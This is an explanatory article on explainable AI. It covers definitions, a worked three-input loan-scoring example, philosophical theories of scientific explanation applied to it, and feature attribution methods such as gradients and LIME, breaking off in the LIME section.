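# Explainable AI: methods of explanation and what counts as a satisfying one

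## What is being explained and what the terms mean

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into explaining, in terms a person can use, why a machine-learning model gave a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data through a fitting procedure called training, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use these models to score applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on models trained on text. An explanation may be a list of numbers showing how much each input counted, a comparison with a case that came out differently, a simpler model that imitates the original, a diagram of a network's working parts, or a few sentences the model wrote about its own answer.

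Researchers have no agreed definition of what such an explanation must achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a formal definition in only 11% of 617 conference papers. In a widely used informal definition from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an AI system is explainable to an audience if it gives them details or reasons that make its functioning clear to them. The definition needs to include the audience because what is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a loan applicant. It does not require the details or reasons to be accurate, and much of the dispute in the field is about accuracy.

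The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could list the hand-written rules behind a conclusion. Machine learning brought better performance but lost that ability. For this reason, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that made the name "explainable AI" popular, described the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". It was issued by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which wanted users to understand AI systems, manage them and trust them to the right degree. Its examples of users were an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to spend resources on an algorithm's recommendation and a test operator who must decide when to use an autonomous vehicle. The four-year programme began in May 2017, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), with eleven teams building systems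 and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The European data protection regulation of 2016 also increased interest in explainable AI, because many people read some of its provisions as a right to an explanation.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Most of the models that raise the problem are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability of default. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a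 list of numbers, updates each list through the layers using information from earlier tokens, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on example data. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, which makes the model what *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls a fixed function with parameters.

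Anyone who holds the weights can therefore reproduce every step from input to output. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider the extreme case of a network that "explains" itself by printing all its weights and activations. They judge the printout neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for any but trivial problems. A large language model has billions of weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning by itself because its effect depends on thousands of others. The printout doesn't show which weights mattered to a particular output or what would have changed that output. Someone who asks why an applicant was turned down wants the relevant parts of the calculation, described in terms of things like income and savings.

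### One model, three things to explain

A model small enough to check by hand makes the distinctions easier to see. Suppose that a lender's model looks at three facts about an applicant: high income (*I*), a clean repayment record (*R*) and savings (*S*). Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The score is

30*I* + 20*R* + 40*IR* + 40*S*,

and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The term 40*IR* counts only when income and record are both 1, so a clean record is worth 20 points to an applicant on a low income and 60 points to one on a high income. There are eight possible applicants.

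| High income | Clean record | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse (Ben) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | approve (Ann) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 130 | approve |

Ann has a high income and a clean record but no savings. She scores 90 and gets the loan. Ben has the same income and also has no savings, but he has missed payments. He scores 30 and the lender refuses him.

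Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that work on XAI often leaves the explanandum unclear. Ben's case contains at least three explananda. Ben wants to know why the lender refused him, and the answer concerns his own inputs. Only his income earned him any points, and they left him 30 short. An auditor wants to know the model's rule, which can be given as the formula, the table, or the statement that the lender approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of the three things. An economist may want to know why borrowers like Ben default. The formula can't answer this because it records only which facts went together with default in past loans, and something the model has no information about, such as unstable work, might cause both missed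 payments and default.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Fewer of these patients died because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is therefore a correct explanation of the model's output, but "asthma protects against pneumonia" is a false explanation of what happens to patients. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern, and patients could have died. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, hold that XAI methods by default explain the model and not the world. In their example, a model that predicts loan default might use an applicant's age only to remove age-related variation from other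 inputs that do predict default. Age would then considerably affect the model's predictions even though it had no direct relationship with default.

Which method works better also depends on what is being explained, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compared two versions of a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One, which they call true to the model, gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. The other, which they call true to the data, also spreads credit to inputs correlated with those, even if the model ignores them. On records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a model to predict default and then reset each applicant's inputs to the average, one at a time, in the order of importance that each version gave. The order that was true to the model brought the predicted risk down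 much faster. In a second test, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. The loan test measures success by the model's own predictions, which is right for a refused applicant because the model determines whether that person gets the loan. The same measure would be circular if the aim were to learn about debt.

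### Terms for kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as Ben's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. For a model with three yes-or-no inputs, a global explanation fits in a table of eight rows. Thirty such inputs would need more than a billion rows, so a global explanation of a realistic model has to leave things out. A local explanation can be exact with much less work, but it may not apply to the next applicant.

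The lender's formula is an interpretable model, which is a model built so that a person can read its decision rule directly. Suppose the lender had instead trained a network with ten thousand weights that gave the same eight scores. Every row of the table would still be correct, but nobody could work out the table by reading the weights. The lender would need a separate procedure, applied after training, that leaves the network unchanged and produces a post hoc explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern models, including language models.

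Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton suggests a strict test in which a person, given the input and the model's parameters, should be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep decision tree or a formula with thousands of terms fails this test, and a compact neural network may do better than either. Even a simple model's weights can be misread. Lipton notes that in a weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

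Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with what is known about the physical system. In their usage, a model can be interpretable without being explainable.

Faithfulness and plausibility are the two most important terms for judging an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose a loan officer tells Ben, "We don't lend to people who have missed payments." Ben may well believe this, since lenders do care about missed payments, but it is false of this model, which gives the loan to an applicant with a high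 income, missed payments and savings, who scores 70. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a system with a second component that learns from justifications written by people and then writes one for each decision. Its training rewards text that resembles what a person would write, but doesn't guarantee that the text is connected to the calculation that produced the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

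An explanation can be faithful to what a model does or to how it does it. "Approve anyone with at least two of the three" matches all eight of the lender's decisions, but it is not faithful to how the model makes them, which is by adding up points. If the lender raised the bar from 60 to 65, the applicant with a clean record and savings but a low income would lose the loan despite having two of the three. Someone who knew only the counting rule would not have predicted this.

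### What would make an explanation satisfying

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it, or it can satisfy a standard. The loan officer's sentence might satisfy Ben while failing any standard of accuracy. Lipton drew on this distinction in asking how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". According to Gunning and Aha, the DARPA programme measured user satisfaction by users' own ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was, and separately measured how well users understood the system, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

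People want explanations to meet at least four standards. One is faithfulness, which means that the explanation is true to the model. Another is intelligibility, which means that the person it is for can follow it and draw correct conclusions from it. Intelligibility depends on the recipient, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) even defines a good explanation by its fit with the recipient's mental model, the working picture of the system that the person already has. Freiesleben and König don't accept that the recipient determines everything. They separate the question of what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon, which calls for conceptual analysis, from the question of which explanation is good for a given person, which calls for studies of people. They argue that without an answer to the first question, there is no limit to the candidate explanations that could be tested on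 people.

An explanation should also be useful, meaning that it should help someone do what they need to do. "With savings you would have scored 70" gives Ben something to work towards. "With a clean record you would have scored 90" is equally true but helps him little, because he cannot undo a missed payment. Usefulness depends on the explanation's purpose. Freiesleben and König observe that an explanation meant to guide an applicant's next steps should leave out age, which the applicant cannot lower, but one meant to help the applicant contest the decision may need to include it, because age discrimination would be grounds for complaint.

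The remaining standard is that the explanation justify the decision. Freiesleben and König define justifications as good reasons for a decision and explanations as the actual reasons. Either can exist without the other. Suppose Ben already owes more than he could repay. That is a good reason to refuse him, but it cannot be the reason for his score because the model has no input for existing debt. Or suppose *I* recorded whether the applicant lived in a rich neighbourhood. The arithmetic of Ben's refusal would be the same, and an explanation that laid it out would be perfectly faithful but would also give him good grounds to object.

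Each standard needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can sometimes prove that an explanation is true to the model. Otherwise, they test it by changing an input or switching off an internal part and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Asking people whether the explanation seems right cannot settle this. To assess intelligibility, researchers do have to ask people or, better, test whether they can predict what the model will do in a new case. To show that an explanation is useful, researchers have to give people a real task and compare them with others who do it without the explanation, as in DARPA's evaluation plan. Experiments can establish facts relevant to justification, such as that a model relies on neighbourhood, but deciding whether that is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan requires ethical argument and law. Freiesleben and König endorse the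 principle, from computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, that the type of evaluation should match the claim. The literature follows this principle unevenly. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who had a language model read the 617 papers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users.

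## What philosophical theories ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a true statement an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, where an entry can describe a species accurately in every detail without explaining how it develops or behaves. These philosophers had planets, gases and diseases in mind, but their theories can also be tried on Ben's refusal. The lender's formula is fully visible, so any difficulty in explaining the refusal comes from the theory and not the model.

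### Deriving an outcome from laws

The modern debate starts with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the situation. For example, if someone puts a mercury thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube of mercury and that it is in hot water. It follows that the tube widens first, which lowers the mercury, and that the mercury then heats up and rises.

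Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The event's description must follow logically from the explanans, which is the set of statements used to explain the event. The explanans must also contain a law that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. Anyone who had such an argument in advance could have used it to predict the event. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore regard "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

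The explanation of Ben's refusal easily meets the conditions if the formula and the 60-point cutoff count as laws. Together with his three inputs, they entail a score of 30 and therefore a refusal. An interpretable model provides a derivation like this for every output, as the rule lists of the old expert systems did.

Some arguments meet the conditions without explaining their conclusions. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. The same problem arises with the lender's model. One can deduce that Ben missed payments from the formula, his high income, his lack of savings and the refusal. The refusal is good evidence that he missed payments,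 but it doesn't explain why he missed them.

Irrelevant facts cause a similar problem. All table salt that a witch has hexed dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this hexed salt will dissolve, although the hex has nothing to do with it. A clerk could likewise deduce that the lender would refuse Ben from the true generalisation that it refuses everyone with his income, record and savings who applies on a Tuesday, although the day is irrelevant.

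### Tracing causes and changing them

The obvious diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and that the hex causes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts by Wesley Salmon to build causes into the theory. The earlier one used probabilities. A man who takes birth-control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this because they don't change the probability of pregnancy among men. Salmon proposed dividing a population into groups so that the probability of the outcome differs between groups and no further fact changes it within a group. We then explain a case by identifying which group it belongs to.

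Salmon's method divides the lender's applicants into two groups. Those with at least two of the three things have a 100% chance of approval, and those with fewer, including Ben, have none. The method therefore yields the counting rule, not the formula. AI methods that summarise how a model's outputs vary across many inputs are similar. Salmon's proposal fails as a theory of causes because different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. If *B* causes both *A* and *C*, the statistical relations among the three are the same as if *A* causes *B* and *B* causes *C*.

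In Salmon's later theory, to explain an event is to trace the causal processes and interactions that led to it and that make it up. A process is causal if it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps making it. A complete log of the computer's work on Ben's application would count as an explanation under this theory. Christopher Hitchcock objected that the theory doesn't separate the relevant features of a process from the rest. A chalked cue gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of chalk. Both travel with the ball, but only the momentum explains where it goes. The printout of weights and activations that Sheh and Monteath rejected has the same defect.

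In James Woodward's theory, whether something is relevant depends on what would change if it were different. As *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) summarizes the theory, *X* causes *Y* if manipulating *X* changes *Y* or its probability distribution. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but altering the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. Wiping off the chalk doesn't alter the ball's path. For Ben, either savings or a clean record would have reversed the decision. Losing his high income would have lowered the score to 0 without changing the decision. The closest AI method is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Researchers apply the same idea inside a network when they alter a unit and observe the output.

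A harder case is the applicant who has none of the three things and scores 0. A high income alone would bring the score to 30, a clean record to 20 and savings to 40, and the lender would still refuse. If we change one input at a time, none of them seems to have caused the refusal. Woodward deals with such cases by allowing tests in which the other inputs have values they didn't actually have. Income then counts as a cause because it would matter if the applicant had savings. This gives the right result, but someone has to decide which hypothetical settings to consider, and with thousands of inputs that decision can determine the explanation.

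Woodward's theory also leaves out explanations that don't seem to be causal. Nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention could change that.

### Mechanisms and unification

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) started from biology, where an explanation usually describes parts working together, as when one nerve cell releases a chemical that acts on the next. In Craver's definition, which Yao quotes, a mechanism consists of "entities and activities organized such that they exhibit the explanandum phenomenon". The lender's model has a mechanism in this sense, with one part for each term of the formula, another that adds the terms and another that compares the total with 60. In Ben's case, the part for the combination of income and record contributed nothing.

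If the lender had used the network with ten thousand weights, a mechanistic explanation would have to find the units that do these jobs. The theory doesn't guarantee that such units exist. A clean record affects the network's scores differently when income is high, but the network could spread that work over all its weights so that no part does it alone. The mechanist must also decide what level of detail to stop at. Yao points out that nobody explains a program by the movement of electrons in the processor, even though the electrons carry it out. Craver includes only what makes a difference to the contrast someone asked about, so the mechanist borrows from Woodward to decide which parts to mention.

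Philip Kitcher argued instead that science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton did with planets, tides and falling stones. His account handles the hexed salt example because an argument from the chemistry of salt covers both hexed and ordinary samples, so the explanation doesn't need the witch. A unifying explanation of Ben's refusal would present it as one instance of a rule that covers every applicant. The closest AI methods are global ones, such as fitting a simpler surrogate model to imitate a complex one.

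The most economical explanation may not identify the causes, however. With Newton's laws, one can derive where Mars is today from where it will be next year, using the same pattern of argument as a forward prediction, but next year's position doesn't explain today's. In the lender's case, "at least two of the three" is shorter than the formula and covers the same eight decisions, but the model doesn't decide by counting. A unificationist can reply that the formula covers more once we include what happens when the lender moves the bar to 65. But this adds to what has to be explained. For the eight decisions alone, unification gives no reason to prefer what the model actually computes.

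### Contrasts and context

All these theories treat explanation as a relation between facts. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) instead treats an explanation as an answer to a question, and the same words can express different questions. Three things define a why-question: its topic *P*, the fact being asked about; a contrast class *X*, made up of *P* and its alternatives; and a relevance relation *R*, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. The answer to "Why does the blood circulate?" is "because the heart pumps it" if the questioner wants a cause, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" if the questioner wants a function. An answer has the form "*P* in contrast to the rest of *X* because *A*". It is true if *P* and *A* are true and the other members of *X* are false, and it counts as an answer only if *A* stands in the relation *R* to *P* and *X*.

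Van Fraassen reverses the flagpole example with a short story. A guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over a terrace, and the owner cites the tower's height. A maid later says that the owner built the tower on the spot where he killed a woman he loved, and made it that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had declared his love. In her account, the shadow's length explains the tower's height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of explanation depends on people's interests and background beliefs. A defender of causal accounts can reply that the owner's intention, which came before the tower, explains its height.

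The right explanation of Ben's refusal depends on whom he is compared with. If he asks why the lender refused him and not Ann, the answer is his missed payments, because they have the same income and neither has savings. If he asks why it refused him and not another applicant who also has a high income and missed payments but got the loan with 70 points, the answer is his lack of savings. Each answer would be wrong for the other question, even though the model and the decision are the same.

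The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why *P* happened rather than *Q* must cite a cause of *P* that has no counterpart in the history of not-*Q*. In his example, Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Smith doesn't. Only Jones had syphilis, which explains why he rather than Smith has paresis. It doesn't really explain why Jones has it, since most people with syphilis never develop it. *Discussion*, a paper on the contrast theory, denies that contrasts add anything, arguing that "why *P*?" and "why *P* rather than *Q*?" are equivalent when properly understood. The paresis case is evidence against this, because Jones's syphilis explains the difference between him and Smith but leaves largely open why Jones has paresis. For the same reason, an AI explanation method that compares Ben with a different case from the one he had in mind will answer the wrong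 question.

Van Fraassen assesses an answer by how probable it is given what we already accept, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less likely. Suppose the topic and nine alternatives each have a probability of 9.9%. An answer that lowers the topic to 9% and makes the alternatives negligible strongly favours the topic. To see how an answer can become irrelevant, suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admits both at about the same rate, because women apply more to departments that reject most people. The fact that Janet is a woman appears to help explain her rejection until we learn that she applied in history, after which her sex adds nothing. An explanation that blamed Ben's postcode would fail the same test. Postcodes may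 correlate with savings, but once we know his three inputs, his postcode makes no difference to the decision.

Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation, so with a suitable *R* any truth can explain any other. If someone asked for an astrological reason, Ben's date of birth could explain his refusal. Van Fraassen does let even a witch's spell count as relevant at first, and relies on a later assessment to reject such answers. He admits that this part of the theory is incomplete and says he is less confident of it. Among AI methods, counterfactual explanations with a chosen contrast case (the alternative the questioner has in mind) come closest to his structure. A chatbot that lets Ben specify what he is asking could also supply this structure, but that would not guarantee that its answers are true of the model.

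### Does a neural network have a scientific explanation?

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that these theories already apply to neural networks. Their main premise is that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If an outcome follows from law *L*, it also follows from a long list of laws that together entail *L*, and the longer argument is still a deduction. To explain why a network classified an image as it did, they would list all its weights, connections and input values, and derive the class from them. They make the same claim for Hempel's statistical model, for Salmon's account based on processes, and for explanation by mechanisms.

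In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim "neural networks are scientifically explainable" is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, since every output has causes. It is false if "explainable" means that someone can always give a true description of those causes.

Some of Páez's arguments for the second half are weaker than others. One is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. This affects outsiders who see only inputs and outputs, but a developer who has the trained network can read its weights from a file. Páez also holds that the same inputs may not give the same decision. Retraining can change the decision, and a chatbot may pick its words at random from the probabilities it computes, but a trained network with fixed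 weights and no random step gives the same output each time.

A better argument is that a trained network is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights describes one artefact made for one purpose. Erasmus and colleagues can reply that the function defined by the weights covers every possible input, including applicants who don't exist yet. That makes it general over inputs, though not a law of nature. Páez's strongest point is that even with all the weights in view, nobody can explain in terms a person can follow how they connect the inputs to the output. Erasmus and colleagues would accept this but deny that it matters, because they explicitly set aside how good or manageable an explanation is. The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues use it for the derivation, while Páez thinks a derivation nobody can follow does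 not give people what they want from XAI.

Páez therefore proposes replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI", and judging understanding by how successfully a person uses the system. This allows for simplified models that are only "true enough". Ben's derivation is complete on either view, but on Páez's view he understands the model only if he can use it, for example to work out that savings would get him the loan.

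### Several kinds of explanation and different hearers

If each theory captures some explanations and misses others, there may be several kinds of explanation. Yao distinguishes four in XAI. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, which for Ben's loan might include the part of the network that handles repayment records. Explication makes an output understandable, and here could be the sentence "you had no savings". Expectation gives stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, which might include the two-of-three rule. Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, and could give the lender's reasons for letting a model decide.

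Yao judges each kind of explanation by whether it identifies a place where someone could intervene to get the change they want. If someone asks why a model labels an image as it does, an answer about the important pixels helps them change the label on similar images, but it doesn't replace an answer about the mix of labels in the training data, which helps them change what a retrained model would do, or vice versa. Yao also treats truth and understanding as separate criteria. For example, physics teachers start with Newton's theory, which is strictly false, because students understand it better than relativity.

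This pluralism is less radical than it sounds, because all four kinds of explanation rely on Woodward's idea that causes are things one can manipulate. Someone who believes in a single theory of explanation could accept Yao's scheme as a list of that theory's uses. The counterexamples to Hempel, Salmon and Kitcher don't prove pluralism either, since a correct single theory could still exist even though several have failed.

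Pragmatists go further and tie explanation to the hearer's purpose. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes a version of this view in which a rationale may count as an explanation, for a given purpose, if it helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. The paper rejects this version, arguing that current evidence more directly supports crediting language models with producing rationales than with explaining decisions. The loan officer's sentence about missed payments might well move Ben to contest the refusal, and on the purely practical test that would count in the sentence's favour even though it is false.

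*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that Woodward and his followers make the opposite mistake: they recommend causal information because it is useful, but leave the user out of the theory, except for letting context fix the contrast class. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much of the context can be made explicit. In *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Woodward and Ross (2025) call a pragmatic theory thoroughgoing only if the contextual element remains even after the context has been made explicit. By that standard, Ben's example supports only a modest pragmatism, because once he says he means "rather than Ann", the model's formula determines the answer, whoever is asking.

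Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a definition must also take into account the hearer's prior belief in each fact that the explanation could offer. Suppose Ben is refused a loan. He knows that he missed payments but believes that the lender has his savings on record. He learns nothing new from "you missed payments", but "we have no record of any savings" changes his understanding of what happened, and he can send in a bank statement. Both facts pass the counterfactual test, so that test alone isn't enough to decide which one to give him.

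Mahon and colleagues argue that the outputs of language models are hard to explain well under such a definition. Difficulties could arise because a paragraph from a chatbot depends on every earlier token and on billions of weights. Many small changes to the prompt would alter some words, but few single facts would account for the whole paragraph. A typical user also has no prior beliefs about the internal activations that a more detailed explanation would include.

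### Is the causal model the ground truth?

Unlike the pluralists, Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that there is a ground truth against which to check explanations, namely the causal model of the system in question. Karimi considers this model both necessary and sufficient for explanation. Researchers often blame the disorder in XAI on the lack of such a ground truth.

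The argument uses structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has variables to be explained, background variables taken as given, an equation for how each explained variable depends on its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. It can be used to answer three types of query: what we should expect to observe, what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, and what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different. Karimi sorts the questions of XAI into six, two for each type: what explains the distribution of the data and what factors generate it; how the AI model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work; and why it made a specific decision and why a different input would have changed that decision.

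The argument depends on defining an answer to any of the six questions as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. By standard mathematics, a causal model determines answers to all three types of query, so having the true model is sufficient to compute the answers that this definition counts as correct.

Necessity takes one more assumption. Write *M* for the true causal model, *M′* for any other, and *Q*(*M*) for the answer that *M* gives to question *Q*. The proof needs only two premises:

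- By definition, the correct answer to *Q* is *Q*(*M*).
- By assumption, if *M′* differs from *M*, then *Q*(*M′*) ≠ *Q*(*M*) for at least one of the six questions.

So any model other than the true one gets at least one question wrong, as the theorem states. The theorem needs the assumption because we can reverse the sign of a hidden background variable, adjust the equations to compensate, and get a different model that gives the same answers about everything observable. Karimi therefore has to either assume that the six questions can tell such models apart or exclude those models.

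Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and answers that the definition sets a target. Statisticians similarly define the best possible classifier for a problem, which they can almost never build, and measure real classifiers against it. This is a fair defence of the definition as a proposal, but it would not persuade someone who thinks a good explanation is something else, because the theorems assume the standard that person disputes.

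The necessity result is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns answering all six questions perfectly, and Ben has only one. The two-of-three rule is enough to tell him that savings would have got him the loan. He doesn't need a causal model of the economy to ask about the inputs, but he does need one to work out what to do. If the only way for him to save is to take a lower-paid job with a savings scheme, he will lose the high-income points, score 40 and be refused again. This is a practical reason for Karimi's insistence on causes, and it doesn't depend on the theorems.

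A pluralist can accept the causal framework but point out that its six questions are about three different things and have different tests of success. A pragmatist can add that a complete answer is usually a bad one. The true causal model of a large network would include every weight, so someone still has to choose a topic, a contrast and a level of detail. Karimi concedes much of this, saying that the causal grounding an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective, that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that even a perfect model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. Karimi also concedes that causal models are hard to identify, because even unlimited observational data often leave several causal graphs possible, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.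 These limits apply much more to the world outside the model than to the network itself, because the developer already has the network's equations.

### How far argument can go

A single counterexample can refute a definition. Nobody needed an experiment to see that Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions allow the length of a shadow to explain the height of a flagpole. The counterexample does rely on readers agreeing that the shadow doesn't explain the height, and when judgements are less uniform, psychologists have to find out what people accept. Argument can also identify premises that a conclusion depends on, such as Karimi's definition, or show that two parties mean different things by a word, as Páez and Erasmus and colleagues do. It can't determine whether a particular network has parts that do separate jobs, or whether a method said to identify the causes of an output actually does. Researchers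 have to answer those questions for individual models and methods, by proof or experiment.

These theories also do not address whether a decision was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "explaining" a decision can mean justifying it, and that the theories were not meant to cover that sense.

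## Mathematical derivations of how much each input contributed

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input contributed to an output. For Ann, who scored 90 with a high income, a clean record and no savings, it divides the credit for those 90 points among her three inputs. If the lender's formula only added separate points for each input, each input's contribution would be its own points. The term 40*IR* is harder to divide because Ann earned those 40 points by having both a high income and a clean record.

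Feature attribution is the kind of explanation practitioners use most. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% had used it, and they named 16 different techniques. Much of this work builds on four ideas published between 2013 and 2017: gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The last three are still standard tools, and plain gradients are still used within other methods. Research has partly moved on to other topics. In the same group's survey of 617 papers, 18% were about feature attribution, compared with 31% about concepts and 19% about mechanisms inside networks.

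### Gradients and saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of a photograph mattered to the label a network gave it. If the label's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show this. Close to any particular image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The weights of this approximation are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the label's score changes as each pixel changes. A single backward pass through the network computes all these rates. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of each rate, ignoring its sign, in a picture called a saliency map.

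They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they hadn't trained their network on object locations. So the maps contain information about where objects are, but this doesn't show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

To calculate gradients for Ann, we have to let the three inputs take any value from 0 to 1. The gradient for income is 30 + 40*R*, which is 70 for Ann because *R* is 1. The gradient for her record is 20 + 40*I*, or 60, and the gradient for savings is 40. Savings therefore has a substantial gradient even though it contributed none of Ann's 90 points, because a gradient measures how fast the score would change if an input changed slightly, rather than how much that input contributed.

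A common adjustment is to multiply each rate by the input's value. This gives 70 for income, 60 for the record and 0 for savings, but the total is 130 because the 40-point bonus counts twice. Gradients also fail when a model's output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only input gets no credit even though it produced the whole output.

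### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. It has four steps:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a document contains or which patches an image has.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random selections of these components, and run the model on each copy.
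3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few components to the model's outputs, counting errors on nearby copies more heavily.

Formally, if *f* is the model and *g* is the simple model offered as the explanation, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*).

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any *g* with more than *K* components, which limits the length of the list.

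In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new posts from the same collection. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, a pattern that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

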